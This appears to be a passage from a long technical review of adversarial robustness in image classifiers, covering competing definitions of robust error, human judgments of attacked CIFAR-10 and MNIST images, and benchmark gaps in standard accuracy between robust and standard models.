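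Under the corrupted-instance definition, which is the usual robust error, the classifier must predict the original input's label everywhere within ε of that input. Under the error-region definition, it must predict the true label of each perturbed input, even if that differs from the original's. The prediction-change definition counts an error whenever a perturbation changes the classifier's prediction, regardless of the true label.

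For example, let x be uniform between 0 and 1, with label 1 above 0.5 and label 0 otherwise, and let ε be 0.1. Three classifiers have these errors:

| Classifier | Standard error | Corrupted instance | Error region | Prediction change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True classifier (threshold 0.5) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Threshold 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Always 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

The adversary can push any input between 0.4 and 0.6 across the true threshold. The true classifier then changes its answer, which the usual definition counts as an error. Under the error-region definition, the new answer is correct because the true label has changed too.

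Under the usual definition, the true classifier's robust error of 0.2 is the lowest possible. The adversary can move both x and x + 0.2 to the same point for any x between 0.3 and 0.5, so every classifier has a robust error of at least 0.2. The true classifier is therefore among the best on both accuracy and robustness, and there is no trade-off between them. The prediction-change definition does produce a trade-off here, but a trivial one, since a classifier that gives every input the same answer is perfectly robust but useless.

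In the striped distribution of Zhang and colleagues, the definitions disagree completely:

| Classifier | Standard error | Corrupted instance | Error region | Prediction change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always +1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

Under the usual definition, the constant classifier is more robust than the Bayes classifier. Under the error-region definition, the constant classifier is wrong on every input, because each one is within ε of a stripe labelled −1. The Bayes classifier makes no errors under this definition. More generally, if every input has one true label, the true labelling has neither standard nor adversarial errors under the error-region definition, so accuracy and robustness cannot conflict if the classifier can be any function.

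*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* favours the error-region definition, partly because the usual one can count the true function as wrong. If the label is the parity of certain bits (whether an odd or even number of them are 1), flipping any one of those bits changes the true label. Under the usual definition, the true function then has a robust error of 100% against an adversary who can flip a single bit.

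### When the definitions agree

The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions coincide if no allowed change alters the true label. If the classifier is also right on every unmodified input, the prediction-change definition coincides with them too. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, argue that both conditions roughly hold in practice, so the definitions are nearly equivalent. The second condition holds less closely for robust networks than for ordinary ones. If a network has 87% standard accuracy, its prediction-change error can be up to 13 points lower than its usual robust error, because a wrong answer that stays the same under every allowed change counts as an error only under the usual definition.

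Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, separates "relevant" perturbations, which change the true class, from "irrelevant" ones, which don't. A good classifier should be robust only to the irrelevant ones. Liu also warns that confusing the definitions can produce claims that only seem contradictory.

The usual definition is sometimes the more lenient one. In one example from a family of problems that Diochnos and colleagues studied, the input is a long string of random bits, and the true label is 1 only if the first 5 bits are all 1. Suppose a learner's rule is too specific and requires the first 50 bits to be 1. The rule is wrong on only about 3% of inputs, because both it and the truth nearly always give 0. Changing the rule's answer takes about 25 flipped bits on average, so the rule looks very robust by the prediction-change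 definition and almost as robust by the usual one. But an adversary can cause a real mistake by flipping the two or three zeros that the first 5 bits typically contain, because the true label becomes 1 while the rule still gives 0.

Definitions also differ in what the adversary knows. The usual definition lets the adversary choose a perturbation after seeing the label, while *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) assumes that neither the adversary nor the defender knows the outcome. Hiding the label would make little difference in the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, because the adversary could infer it almost perfectly from the weak features.

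### A robust classifier that nobody can learn

The error-region definition ensures that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but finding it may be impossible. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* gives a simple case. The true label copies either the first or the second input bit, and in the data these two bits are always equal. Every training example fits both rules, and either rule has perfect standard accuracy. An adversary who flips one of the bits makes the rules disagree, so any classifier must then be wrong according to one of them. If the true rule was chosen at random, the learner's expected error-region error is at least 1/2, however many examples it sees.

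The paper extends this argument to every nontrivial class of functions. Without assumptions about the distribution, no learner can guarantee low error-region error with a number of examples polynomial in the input size, even if the adversary can flip only one bit. Under this definition, robustness is hard because the learner lacks information, not because robustness conflicts with accuracy.

A small standard error can also become a large error under attack. Diochnos and colleagues proved this for inputs that are uniformly random strings of n bits. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of all strings wrong. Of all sets that size, the one with the fewest strings nearby is a ball, meaning all strings within some number of bit flips of a centre. Even if the errors form a ball, about 1.17√n flips are enough to turn half of all strings into misclassified ones, and about 2.34√n are enough for 99%. With 10,000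 bits, these are about 117 and 234 flips. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy is therefore wrong at least half the time against an adversary who can change little more than 1% of the bits. Higher accuracy improves robustness here, but only perfect accuracy removes the problem. Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not cover image distributions.

### Counting only changes that keep the reference label

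Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, argued that an inexact definition had created the illusion of a trade-off. Their definition needs a reference classifier g, such as human vision. A perturbation is adversarial for f only if three things hold:

- f agrees with g on the original input;
- g gives the perturbed input the same label as the original;
- f gives the perturbed input a different label.

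If f is already wrong on the original input, that counts only as an ordinary mistake. In the threshold example, with the true classifier as reference, the classifier with threshold 0.55 is vulnerable only on inputs between 0.55 and 0.65, which the adversary can move into the misclassified strip without changing their true label.

Let A(f) be the share of inputs with such a perturbation. Suggala and colleagues proved that if g is a Bayes classifier and f can be any function, every minimiser of

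S(f) + λA(f)

is a Bayes classifier, whatever the weight λ. The proof is short. The reference classifier has the lowest possible standard error, and A(g) is zero because g cannot disagree with itself. Since A is never negative, no classifier can have a lower total, and one with a higher standard error cannot match it.

They also worked out when the same is true of the usual definition. It is enough for some Bayes classifier to give the same answer everywhere within ε of almost every input, even if the classes overlap completely. In one of their examples, inputs fall in two squares a distance of 2 apart, and 30% of the labels in each square are those of the other class. For any ℓ∞ budget up to 1, the Bayes classifier still has the lowest adversarial error, and its standard and adversarial errors are both 30%. Their condition is weaker than the separation that Yang and colleagues assumed, which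 rules out noisy labels.

If no Bayes classifier meets the condition, some less accurate classifier becomes optimal when the extra errors under attack (the boundary error) are given enough weight. In the threshold example, the true classifier has no standard error and a boundary error of 0.2. Moving the threshold to 0.6 makes both errors 0.1, which gives a lower weighted total whenever boundary error has more weight than standard error.

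The result depends heavily on the reference classifier. In the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, the Bayes classifier relies mostly on the weak features. If it is the reference, an attack that shifts those features changes its prediction and so no longer counts as adversarial. If the reference predicts the label from the strong feature alone, the attack does not change its prediction, and the trade-off returns. Suggala and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off can return when the reference is not a Bayes classifier. They consider people a reasonable reference because people usually supply the labels. But human vision is not the Bayes classifier on benchmarks where the best networks outscore people.

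Even under a definition that removes the conflict, ordinary training can produce an accurate classifier that is not robust. When data vary in only a few directions, many classifiers are equally accurate and differ only on inputs that never occur. Suggala and colleagues studied a linear model in which most coordinates are always zero. Gradient descent never adjusts the weights on those coordinates, so they keep their random starting values, which an adversary can exploit. The resulting classifier has the lowest possible standard error, yet small perturbations that leave the reference label unchanged make it misclassify at least 95% of inputs.

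Recent work still uses both kinds of definition. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) counts a perturbation as adversarial only if the true label stays the same, so a classifier that always gives the true label has no adversarial perturbations. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) discusses which of two neighbouring inputs should count as the adversarial one, but keeps the usual definition.

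### A budget that varies from input to input

Another way to avoid penalizing the Bayes classifier is to vary the budget by input. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, require a classifier's prediction to stay constant around an input only as far as the Bayes classifier's does. In the threshold example, the prediction at 0.52 must stay the same under changes of up to 0.02, and the prediction at 0.8 under changes of up to 0.3. The Bayes classifier meets this requirement everywhere, so its robust error equals its standard error. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) also varies the size of the protected region to avoid any loss of accuracy.

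Chowdhury and Urner bound how much accuracy the most robust classifier can lose under a fixed perturbation budget. If a share δ of inputs lies within that budget of the Bayes classifier's decision boundary, the most robust classifier has a standard error at most δ above the minimum. This is because the Bayes classifier's robust error is at most δ above its standard error, and the most robust classifier does at least as well under attack. They also show that a budget only slightly too large can make the most accurate and most robust classifiers disagree on half of all inputs.

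Nobody knows the Bayes classifier for real data, so Chowdhury and Urner propose instead to give each training example a radius proportional to its distance from the nearest example with a different label. If the radius is at most half that distance, regions with different labels never overlap. On CIFAR-10, networks would have to be more robust under this rule than under the usual one, because the distances Yang and colleagues measured are large enough to give every training image a radius more than three times the usual size. The adaptive rule is therefore no reason to excuse the accuracy that robust networks lose on CIFAR-10.

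### Comparing the model with the true probabilities

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, applied a similar idea to the training loss. Let p(x) be the true list of class probabilities at x and q(x) the model's list. Adversarial training roughly minimises the first of these quantities, and they proposed the second, which they call the self-consistent robust error (SCORE):

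usual loss: E[ max over x′ within ε of x of KL( p(x) ‖ q(x′) ) ]

SCORE: E[ max over x′ within ε of x of KL( p(x′) ‖ q(x′) ) ]

The usual loss compares the model's output at the perturbed input x′ with the true probabilities at the original input x, so it pushes the model to give the same probabilities throughout the ball of allowed perturbations around x. SCORE compares the model's output at x′ with the true probabilities at x′, so it is zero when the model gives the true probabilities everywhere.

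Suppose two equally common inputs lie within ε of each other, and the true probability of "cat" is 0.6 at one and 0.8 at the other. If the adversary can choose only between these two points, the losses are:

| Model's probability of "cat" | Usual loss | SCORE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.8 (the truth) | 0.098 | 0 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.024 | 0.026 |

The usual loss is lower for a flat model than for the true one. Pang and colleagues consider this excessive smoothing one of the essential reasons for the trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

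SCORE is hard to minimise directly because its gradient depends on how the true probabilities change around each picture. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate this, but the estimates were too noisy. They then replaced the KL divergence with a distance D that obeys the triangle inequality:

D( p(x′), q(x′) ) ≤ D( p(x′), p(x) ) + D( p(x), q(x′) )

The first term on the right does not depend on the model. Let C be the average of its largest value within each ball, and let U be the usual loss measured with D. Then

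|U − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ U + C.

Lowering U therefore lowers an upper bound on SCORE, but once U falls below C, lowering it further raises the lower bound. In the example, C is 0.2 if distance is measured as the absolute difference in the probability of "cat". The flat model has a U of 0.1, so its SCORE must be at least 0.1, and it is exactly 0.1. Pang and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why adversarial training overfits if it runs too long.

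Plain distances trained poorly, so they used the squared Euclidean distance between the two lists of probabilities, to which a version of the bound still applies. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the averages over five runs were:

| Method | Loss | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | KL divergence | 82.46% | 48.39% |
| Adversarial training | Squared error | 82.13% | 49.41% |
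| TRADES | KL divergence | 81.47% | 49.14% |
| TRADES | Squared error | 83.50% | 49.44% |

In TRADES, the new loss raised standard accuracy by 2 points without reducing robustness. With a much larger network and a million generated training images, it raised standard accuracy from 86.94% to 88.57%, while robust accuracy hardly changed, at 63.74%. Those results were near the top of the RobustBench leaderboard in 2022, but the most robust network in Bunzel's 2026 comparison scores well above them on both measures.

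The idea that a robust model should respond somewhat to perturbations still appears in recent work. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) attributes part of the trade-off to models whose internal response to a perturbation is too small. It proposes a training objective that encourages the response to change with the perturbation.

### Does a new definition recover any accuracy?

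One practical objection is that datasets contain no true labels for perturbed pictures, so every method has to approximate them. Pang and colleagues ended up minimising the usual loss with a different measure of distance. Suggala and colleagues left training algorithms for future work, but suggested querying the reference classifier directly or replacing it with a network trained on plenty of related data. Diochnos and colleagues reply that a definition is separate from the method used to estimate it. The usual robust error can estimate the error-region error wherever small changes preserve the true label.

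A more serious objection is that a definition can remove the conflict without making any classifier better. Under the error-region definition, the true labelling is robust by construction, so the absence of a trade-off follows from the definition and is not a finding about photographs. Pang and colleagues assumed that the most probable label stays the same throughout each ball. Under that assumption, their criterion counts the same errors as the usual one, and the Bayes classifier already has the lowest robust error by the usual definition.

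The same assumption weakens their explanation of the lost accuracy. With two classes, the best output at a perturbed input lies between the lowest and highest true probabilities at the inputs that can be perturbed into it, and under this assumption those probabilities are all on the same side of one half. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the usual loss therefore has a minimiser that labels every input correctly. Smoothing can flatten the model's confidence without changing its labels. It could still reduce accuracy when data are limited, and Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of data can produce a trade-off even with SCORE. The 2-point gain is real, since they measured it with the usual test, but a better-behaved loss function could produce it even if their theory were wrong.

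The right definition also depends on the task. Noise in a medical scan doesn't change the patient's correct diagnosis, so a doctor wants the original scan's label even if the altered scan looks like a different disease. The usual definition fits this case, and a conflict between robustness and accuracy under it is a real problem. But if someone edits a handwritten 3 until it is an 8, a classifier should label it 8.

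For benchmark photographs, the dispute therefore depends on whether the permitted changes ever alter what a picture shows. If they do, a model must give some wrong answers to count as robust under the usual definition, so the definition causes part of the lost accuracy. If they don't, the loss needs another explanation.

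## Do perturbed images still show their original class?

Most perturbed images still show their original class, but some do not. In a small study of CIFAR-10, about 7% of the test images no longer matched their labels after an attack within the usual size limit. The standard robustness test scores these images against their original labels, so a classifier can reach 100% robust accuracy only by giving some answers that people would call wrong. This makes robust networks look somewhat worse than they are. It explains much less of their lost standard accuracy, because the ordinary test set does not contain the altered images.

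### How people label attacked CIFAR-10 pictures

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network with 93.68% standard accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Under AutoAttack, it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three of the researchers classified the attacked versions of those images, then the originals, and rated their confidence in each answer as low or high. GPT-4 also classified the attacked versions.

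The three people correctly classified about 64% of the attacked pictures that the network got wrong, roughly 25 points less than on the originals. GPT-4 classified 44% correctly. Nobody looked at the other 7,371 attacked pictures, which the network had classified correctly. If the three people had got all of those right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore estimate that people reach about 90% accuracy on AutoAttack data and that about 10% of the pictures no longer fit their labels.

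The three people would have made some of their errors without the attack. They also misclassified about 11% of the originals, which are tiny and sometimes hard to make out. Hard pictures are overrepresented in the sample, because the network had misclassified about 630 of the 2,629 without any attack. By these figures, the attack accounts for between 6 and 7 of the 9.5 points of human error.

A direct count gives a similar result. Bartoldson and colleagues called a picture valid if at least two of the four judges gave its original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, often because the picture had gained visible features of a bird, a deer or a dog. The others showed no clear object. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises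 both scores:

| Test pictures | Network | People (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.71% | 90.46% |
| Without the 727 invalid ones | 79.49% | 96.46% |

Invalid pictures thus account for just over a quarter of the network's errors under attack, and a gap of 17 points remains without them.

These estimates are rough. They come from one network, one dataset and three human judges, who were all from the team that ran the study and knew that the pictures had been attacked. The human score is also an upper estimate, because it assumes that the judges would have made no errors on the 7,371 pictures they did not see, and because an attack designed to mislead people rather than the network might have lowered it further.

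### Why attacks on robust networks change what people see

Attacks on a very robust network are the most likely to change the class that people see in a picture. An attack on an ordinary network can exploit patterns too faint for people to notice. Many of these patterns don't affect a robust network, so an attack on it has to change the edges, textures and colours that people also use to recognise the picture.

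In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared perturbations made with ordinary and robust versions of the same 50-layer network. They showed the perturbed pictures to online participants for a fifth of a second each and asked them to choose among nine categories. At an ℓ2 budget of 30, perturbations made with the ordinary network barely affected people's answers. When the perturbations were made with a network adversarially trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original class. When they were designed to produce a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Viewing times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds gave similar results.

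The 90% figure does not apply to the standard ImageNet test, whose usual budget of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 change of at most about 6, a fifth of the budget in this experiment. But the difference between the two networks explains why altered pictures became a problem for the benchmark only as networks improved. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 misclassified 54% of the test pictures under attack. Altered pictures can explain few of those errors, because a weaker network misclassifies pictures after changes that people would not notice.

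But recognisable changes do not prove that a network is robust. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed a lecture audience two images attacked within the 8/255 budget. Choosing from a short list of classes, the audience mostly picked the same wrong labels as the network, "road" for a house and "mountain" for the sea. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attacked a smaller version of the same defence and reduced its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 11%. Only some of their perturbations looked meaningful.

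### Changes that people see and the model ignores

The usual test can also count a model's mistake as a success. For example, a perturbation within the budget might make a 3 look like a 5 to people while the model still answers "3". *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls such a picture an invariance-based adversarial example.

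They made these examples from MNIST digits. For each test digit, an algorithm searched the training digits of other classes for a close match, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then moved every pixel towards the match as far as the ℓ∞ budget permitted. A second version changed only a few pixels, but by any amount. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. A digit counted as changed if at least 70% of its judges agreed on a new label:

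| Allowed change | Digits whose class changed for people |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, algorithm | 21% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, algorithm | 37% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% |
| About 25 of the 784 pixels, algorithm | 55% |

At the usual MNIST perturbation limit of 0.3, there is therefore some permitted change to at least a fifth of the digits that makes the standard test count the wrong answer as correct.

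Robust networks classified the changed digits less accurately than an ordinary one did. The algorithm changed 21 digits at a budget of 0.3. An ordinary network matched people's new labels for a third of them, and a network adversarially trained at that budget matched none. These samples are small, but Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks with a range of budgets and found that those trained with larger budgets matched people's labels less often. Jacobsen (2019) had already reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that robust classifiers were more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones.

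Even a mathematical guarantee does not help if the budget is too large. One network was proven to classify at least 87% of the MNIST test digits correctly under every change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the algorithm had altered at that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade digits, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it concerns the original labels, which no longer fit many of the altered digits.

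Choosing a smaller budget doesn't fully solve the problem, because pixel distance is a poor measure of visible change. In one ImageNet picture, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes an ℓ2 change of 19, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. To pass a test with a budget above 19, a model must still label the pineapple picture a goldfinch, but with a budget below 19, it can pass and still fail on noise that nobody would notice. A better distance would always place pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had one could keep one example of each class and give every new picture the label of the nearest example.

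Training on both kinds of adversarial example does not easily solve the problem either. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports a trade-off between resisting one kind and resisting the other, and this trade-off depends on the training procedure.

Robust networks also disagree with people about pictures outside the budget. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two robust ImageNet networks classified differently, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four networks used to make the pictures matched people's choices about half the time. The average had to be one half because every choice matched exactly one of the two networks, so the result shows only that no network was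 much closer to people than the others. The fairer test used 17 other robust networks, which agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

### Separated pictures with ambiguous ones between them

These findings are compatible with the measured distances between classes. By the measurements in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, an MNIST test digit changed by 0.3 is still at least 0.512 from every training digit of another class. Its pixel distance clearly places it in its original class, yet people sometimes see another digit. The same can happen in CIFAR-10 at the usual maximum perturbation.

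The distances describe only pictures in the dataset, but people can also label pictures that no dataset contains, and some of those lie between the classes. The paper notes that some dogs may look like cats, but that standard datasets are quite clean and mostly leave them out. Its theorem guarantees a classifier that gives every perturbed picture its original label. Such a classifier would score 100% on the benchmark but would be wrong, by human standards, on every picture that the attack had turned into something else.

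Mislabelling the in-between pictures need not lower standard accuracy, because they do not occur in the data. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the true class depends on the sign of one feature, whose value is −1/2 or +1/2. A second feature is −1 or +1 and matches the class in, say, 95% of the data, but only because the people who collected the data left out unusual cases. A classifier that copies the second feature has 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy for any perturbation budget below 1. But changing the first feature by slightly more than 1/2 reverses the true class without changing the classifier's prediction. MNIST has similar features. For example, the number of bright pixels should be only weakly related to whether a digit is an 8, but in the dataset it is fairly predictive and hard for an adversary to change.

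The MNIST models fit this account. All the networks in the comparison had 99% standard accuracy, including those whose labels matched people's on none of the digits altered at perturbation size 0.3. Their mistakes on altered digits lowered neither their standard accuracy nor their robust accuracy on the benchmark.

Perturbed images that no longer clearly show their original class could still reduce standard accuracy when used in training. Bartoldson and colleagues give the example of a horse that the ten-step training attack made look partly like a dog. Adversarial training would label this image "horse", which could teach the network to misclassify some real dogs. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) proposes a method that avoids such labels. When an image's class may have changed, the method trains the network towards a mixture of its predictions for the original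 and attacked versions. The paper reports a better balance of robustness and accuracy, and links the risk of a changed class to an image's contrast. The method also changes how the training attacks are made, so the improvement cannot be used to measure how much the wrong labels had reduced accuracy.

### What human vision proves

Raghunathan and colleagues suggested an argument from human vision that assumes people are robust to every permitted change, but the CIFAR-10 study contradicts this assumption. If all the unseen pictures are counted as correct, the three judges would have had about 97% standard accuracy and 90% robust accuracy, both of which are upper estimates.

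Even so, people do much better than the most robust network in Bunzel's comparison, which has about 94% standard accuracy and 75% robust accuracy. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) also conclude that networks are "nowhere near as robust as human vision". They find that even the most robust networks confidently assign vast numbers of pictures to classes that people would not choose.

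The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks, because nobody can attack a person's visual system directly by computing its gradients. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that perturbations made for networks can sway human judgments too. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) argues on mathematical grounds that human vision must also have weaknesses, because a person who labels pictures on a screen is a classifier and is subject to the limits that hold for every classifier. That argument covers all possible images, including random static, so it does not establish how often a small change to a photograph could mislead someone.

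If people decided the correct label of each perturbed picture, they would be robust by definition, so their robustness could not support the argument. The judges' standard accuracy of 97% is also below the 99.5% of the best standard network on CIFAR-10, which supports the reply by Tsipras and colleagues that networks outscore people on some benchmarks. Human vision is therefore good evidence that a classifier can be much more robust than today's networks and no less accurate. It does not prove that perfect robustness is possible at the usual budget, or that a robust classifier can match the best standard accuracy.

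## How much accuracy do robust models lose in practice?

On average, robust models have about 4 to 14 percentage points less standard accuracy than standard models with the same architecture, depending on the dataset and the perturbation budget. This loss may not be necessary, because the figures come from present training methods and a better method might avoid it.

### How RobustBench ranks models

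The main source of comparable figures is RobustBench, where Croce and colleagues rank models by the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has produced. They exclude classifiers that give partly random answers, solve an optimisation problem for each image, or have zero gradients, because these defences often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust.

In April and May 2026, the leaders in the tables of RobustBench and its accompanying software were as follows. The last two columns add the best standard model in Bunzel's comparison, *VanillaBench*:

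| Track | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best standard model | Difference in standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% | 5.8 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 99.50% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 96.08% | 20.9 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 91.00% | 12.4 points |

Bunzel names different leaders because he ranks models by AutoAttack alone. He puts MeanSparse networks first on all four tracks, including the CIFAR-10 network with 75.28% robust accuracy. MeanSparse modifies a network after training to remove small variations from its internal features. A further attack, which computes gradients through a smooth approximation of this removal step, lowered the CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy to 73.10%. The MeanSparse networks on the other tracks lost about 3 points under the same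 attack, and none of the four now ranks first.

RobustBench lists each model's standard and robust accuracy, but not the accuracy the same network would have had after ordinary training. The only standard model in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ table has 94.78% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The top-ranked model's standard accuracy is 1.1 points lower. That gap probably understates the accuracy lost to robust training, because the top-ranked model is a much larger network and was also trained on 300 million synthetic images.

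### The gaps in VanillaBench

Bunzel published *VanillaBench* in July 2026 to supply the missing comparison. It covers 186 models from RobustBench and subtracts the standard accuracy of several reference models from that of each robust one. The references include the best and the median standard model on the Papers with Code leaderboards, the best standard model up to the year the robust one appeared, and a standard model with the same architecture. The average differences, in percentage points, are:

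| Track | Robust models | Best | Median | Best up to the same year | Same architecture | Same architecture, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −11.9 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −29.4 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −17.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

Comparing a robust model with a standard model of the same architecture comes closest to isolating the effect of robust training. The accuracy gap between a robust model and the best standard model also reflects the standard model's size and training data. Matching models by year changes this gap little, because the best standard models on the CIFAR datasets date from 2020 or earlier.

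These averages include many old models. Among CIFAR-10 models built to resist ℓ∞ attacks, average standard accuracy rose from 84.6% for those from 2020 to 91.4% for those from 2024, largely because researchers trained bigger networks on more images. Among all the models in this group, the one closest to the best standard model in standard accuracy is 4.3 points behind it, and it is a mixture of a standard and a robust classifier.

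### How reliable are the gaps?

About half of the architecture matches (94 of 184) use a related network, because Bunzel found no published standard accuracy for the exact network. For example, he matches WideResNet-70-16, a wide residual network, with the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which has 95.34% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10.

He appears to have used that CIFAR-10 figure for CIFAR-100 as well. His leading CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% standard accuracy and a stated gap of 20.21 points, which add up to 95.34%. The standard WideResNet-28-10 reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The average over the ten exact matches, 14.0 points, is therefore a better estimate for CIFAR-100 than 17.5.

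Bunzel's 30 "robust" ImageNet models almost certainly include one that is not robust. The model table that Croce and colleagues publish with their software has 30 ImageNet rows, and the last is an ordinary network with 76.52% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The table's average standard accuracy matches Bunzel's 73.12% only if that network is included. Including it would also explain why he found one ImageNet model that beat its standard counterpart, by 0.39 points. Without it, the average accuracy gap on ImageNet is about 8.8 points.

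Bunzel calls the gap "universally negative", which is true when robust models are compared with the best standard models, but not in every comparison by architecture. On the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 track, three robust versions of WideResNet-70-16 are 0.2 to 0.4 points more accurate than their reference model. This is weak evidence that models can be robust without losing accuracy, because the reference is a smaller network and the robust models were trained on additional images.

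Differences in training data distort the other comparisons too. Bunzel tried to control for them by computing a second set of references from models without extra data, but the best accuracy on every track is the same with and without this filter. The filter evidently fails, since the best ImageNet model it lets through is CoCa, which Google researchers trained on billions of outside images. The gap to the best standard model therefore overstates how much accuracy robust models lose when they are trained only on ImageNet. When a robust network has millions of extra images and its standard counterpart has none, the gap understates the loss, because extra images make standard networks more accurate too, as Raghunathan and colleagues found.

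The accuracy gap also depends on the standard model's training recipe. The standard WideResNet-28-10 has 94.78% accuracy in RobustBench and 96.0% in Bunzel's references, so the choice of source alone can change the gap by more than a percentage point.

Some of the figure captions contradict the tables. One implies that no robust CIFAR-10 model has more than 64% standard accuracy, although the average for these models is 87.5%. Another gives the median for the ten best standard ImageNet models as 93.58%, which is higher than the best model's 91.00%. The tables are more believable, since their average standard accuracies for CIFAR-10 ℓ2 and ImageNet match the RobustBench data.

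### Where the cost is high and where it is low

Models lose more accuracy when they are trained to resist larger perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the average gap is about twice as large for ℓ∞ attacks as for ℓ2 attacks, and the ℓ∞ budget permits changes more than three times as large in ℓ2 distance. RobustBench also contains pairs of WideResNet-70-16 networks from the same paper, one trained against ℓ∞ attacks and the other against ℓ2 attacks. In two such pairs, the ℓ∞ network is less accurate by 2.3 points (93.25% vs. 95.54%) and 3.5 points (92.23% vs. 95.74%).

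The accuracy loss also seems to grow with the number of classes, but the comparisons here cannot separate that effect from those of training data and perturbation budget. At the same ℓ∞ budget, exact matches lose 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, so a shortage of data could produce the same difference. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and a smaller gap than CIFAR-100, but its budget is half as large and it has far more images.

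The datasets rank differently when the loss is measured as a ratio of errors. Robust models make roughly two and a half times as many errors as standard models on CIFAR-10, but only about one and a half times as many on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Standard models already make many errors on these harder datasets, so a smaller ratio can still mean a larger loss in percentage points.

*VanillaBench* does not cover MNIST, where the cost nearly vanished in the TRADES experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

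### Uneven losses

Average accuracy can hide large differences between classes. In *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024) examined six robust CIFAR-10 models with different architectures. On unmodified pictures, each model's accuracy on birds, deer and dogs was below its average across all classes. Under a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, the models were least accurate on deer.

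The class with the lowest accuracy can differ from the class that networks most often predict by mistake. Medi and colleagues also measured the share of all wrong answers that went to each class, and "cat" received the largest share under attack. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong label succeeded more often when that label was "cat" than when it was "deer". The researchers suggest that cat pictures vary so much that the region a network assigns to cats lies close to many other pictures.

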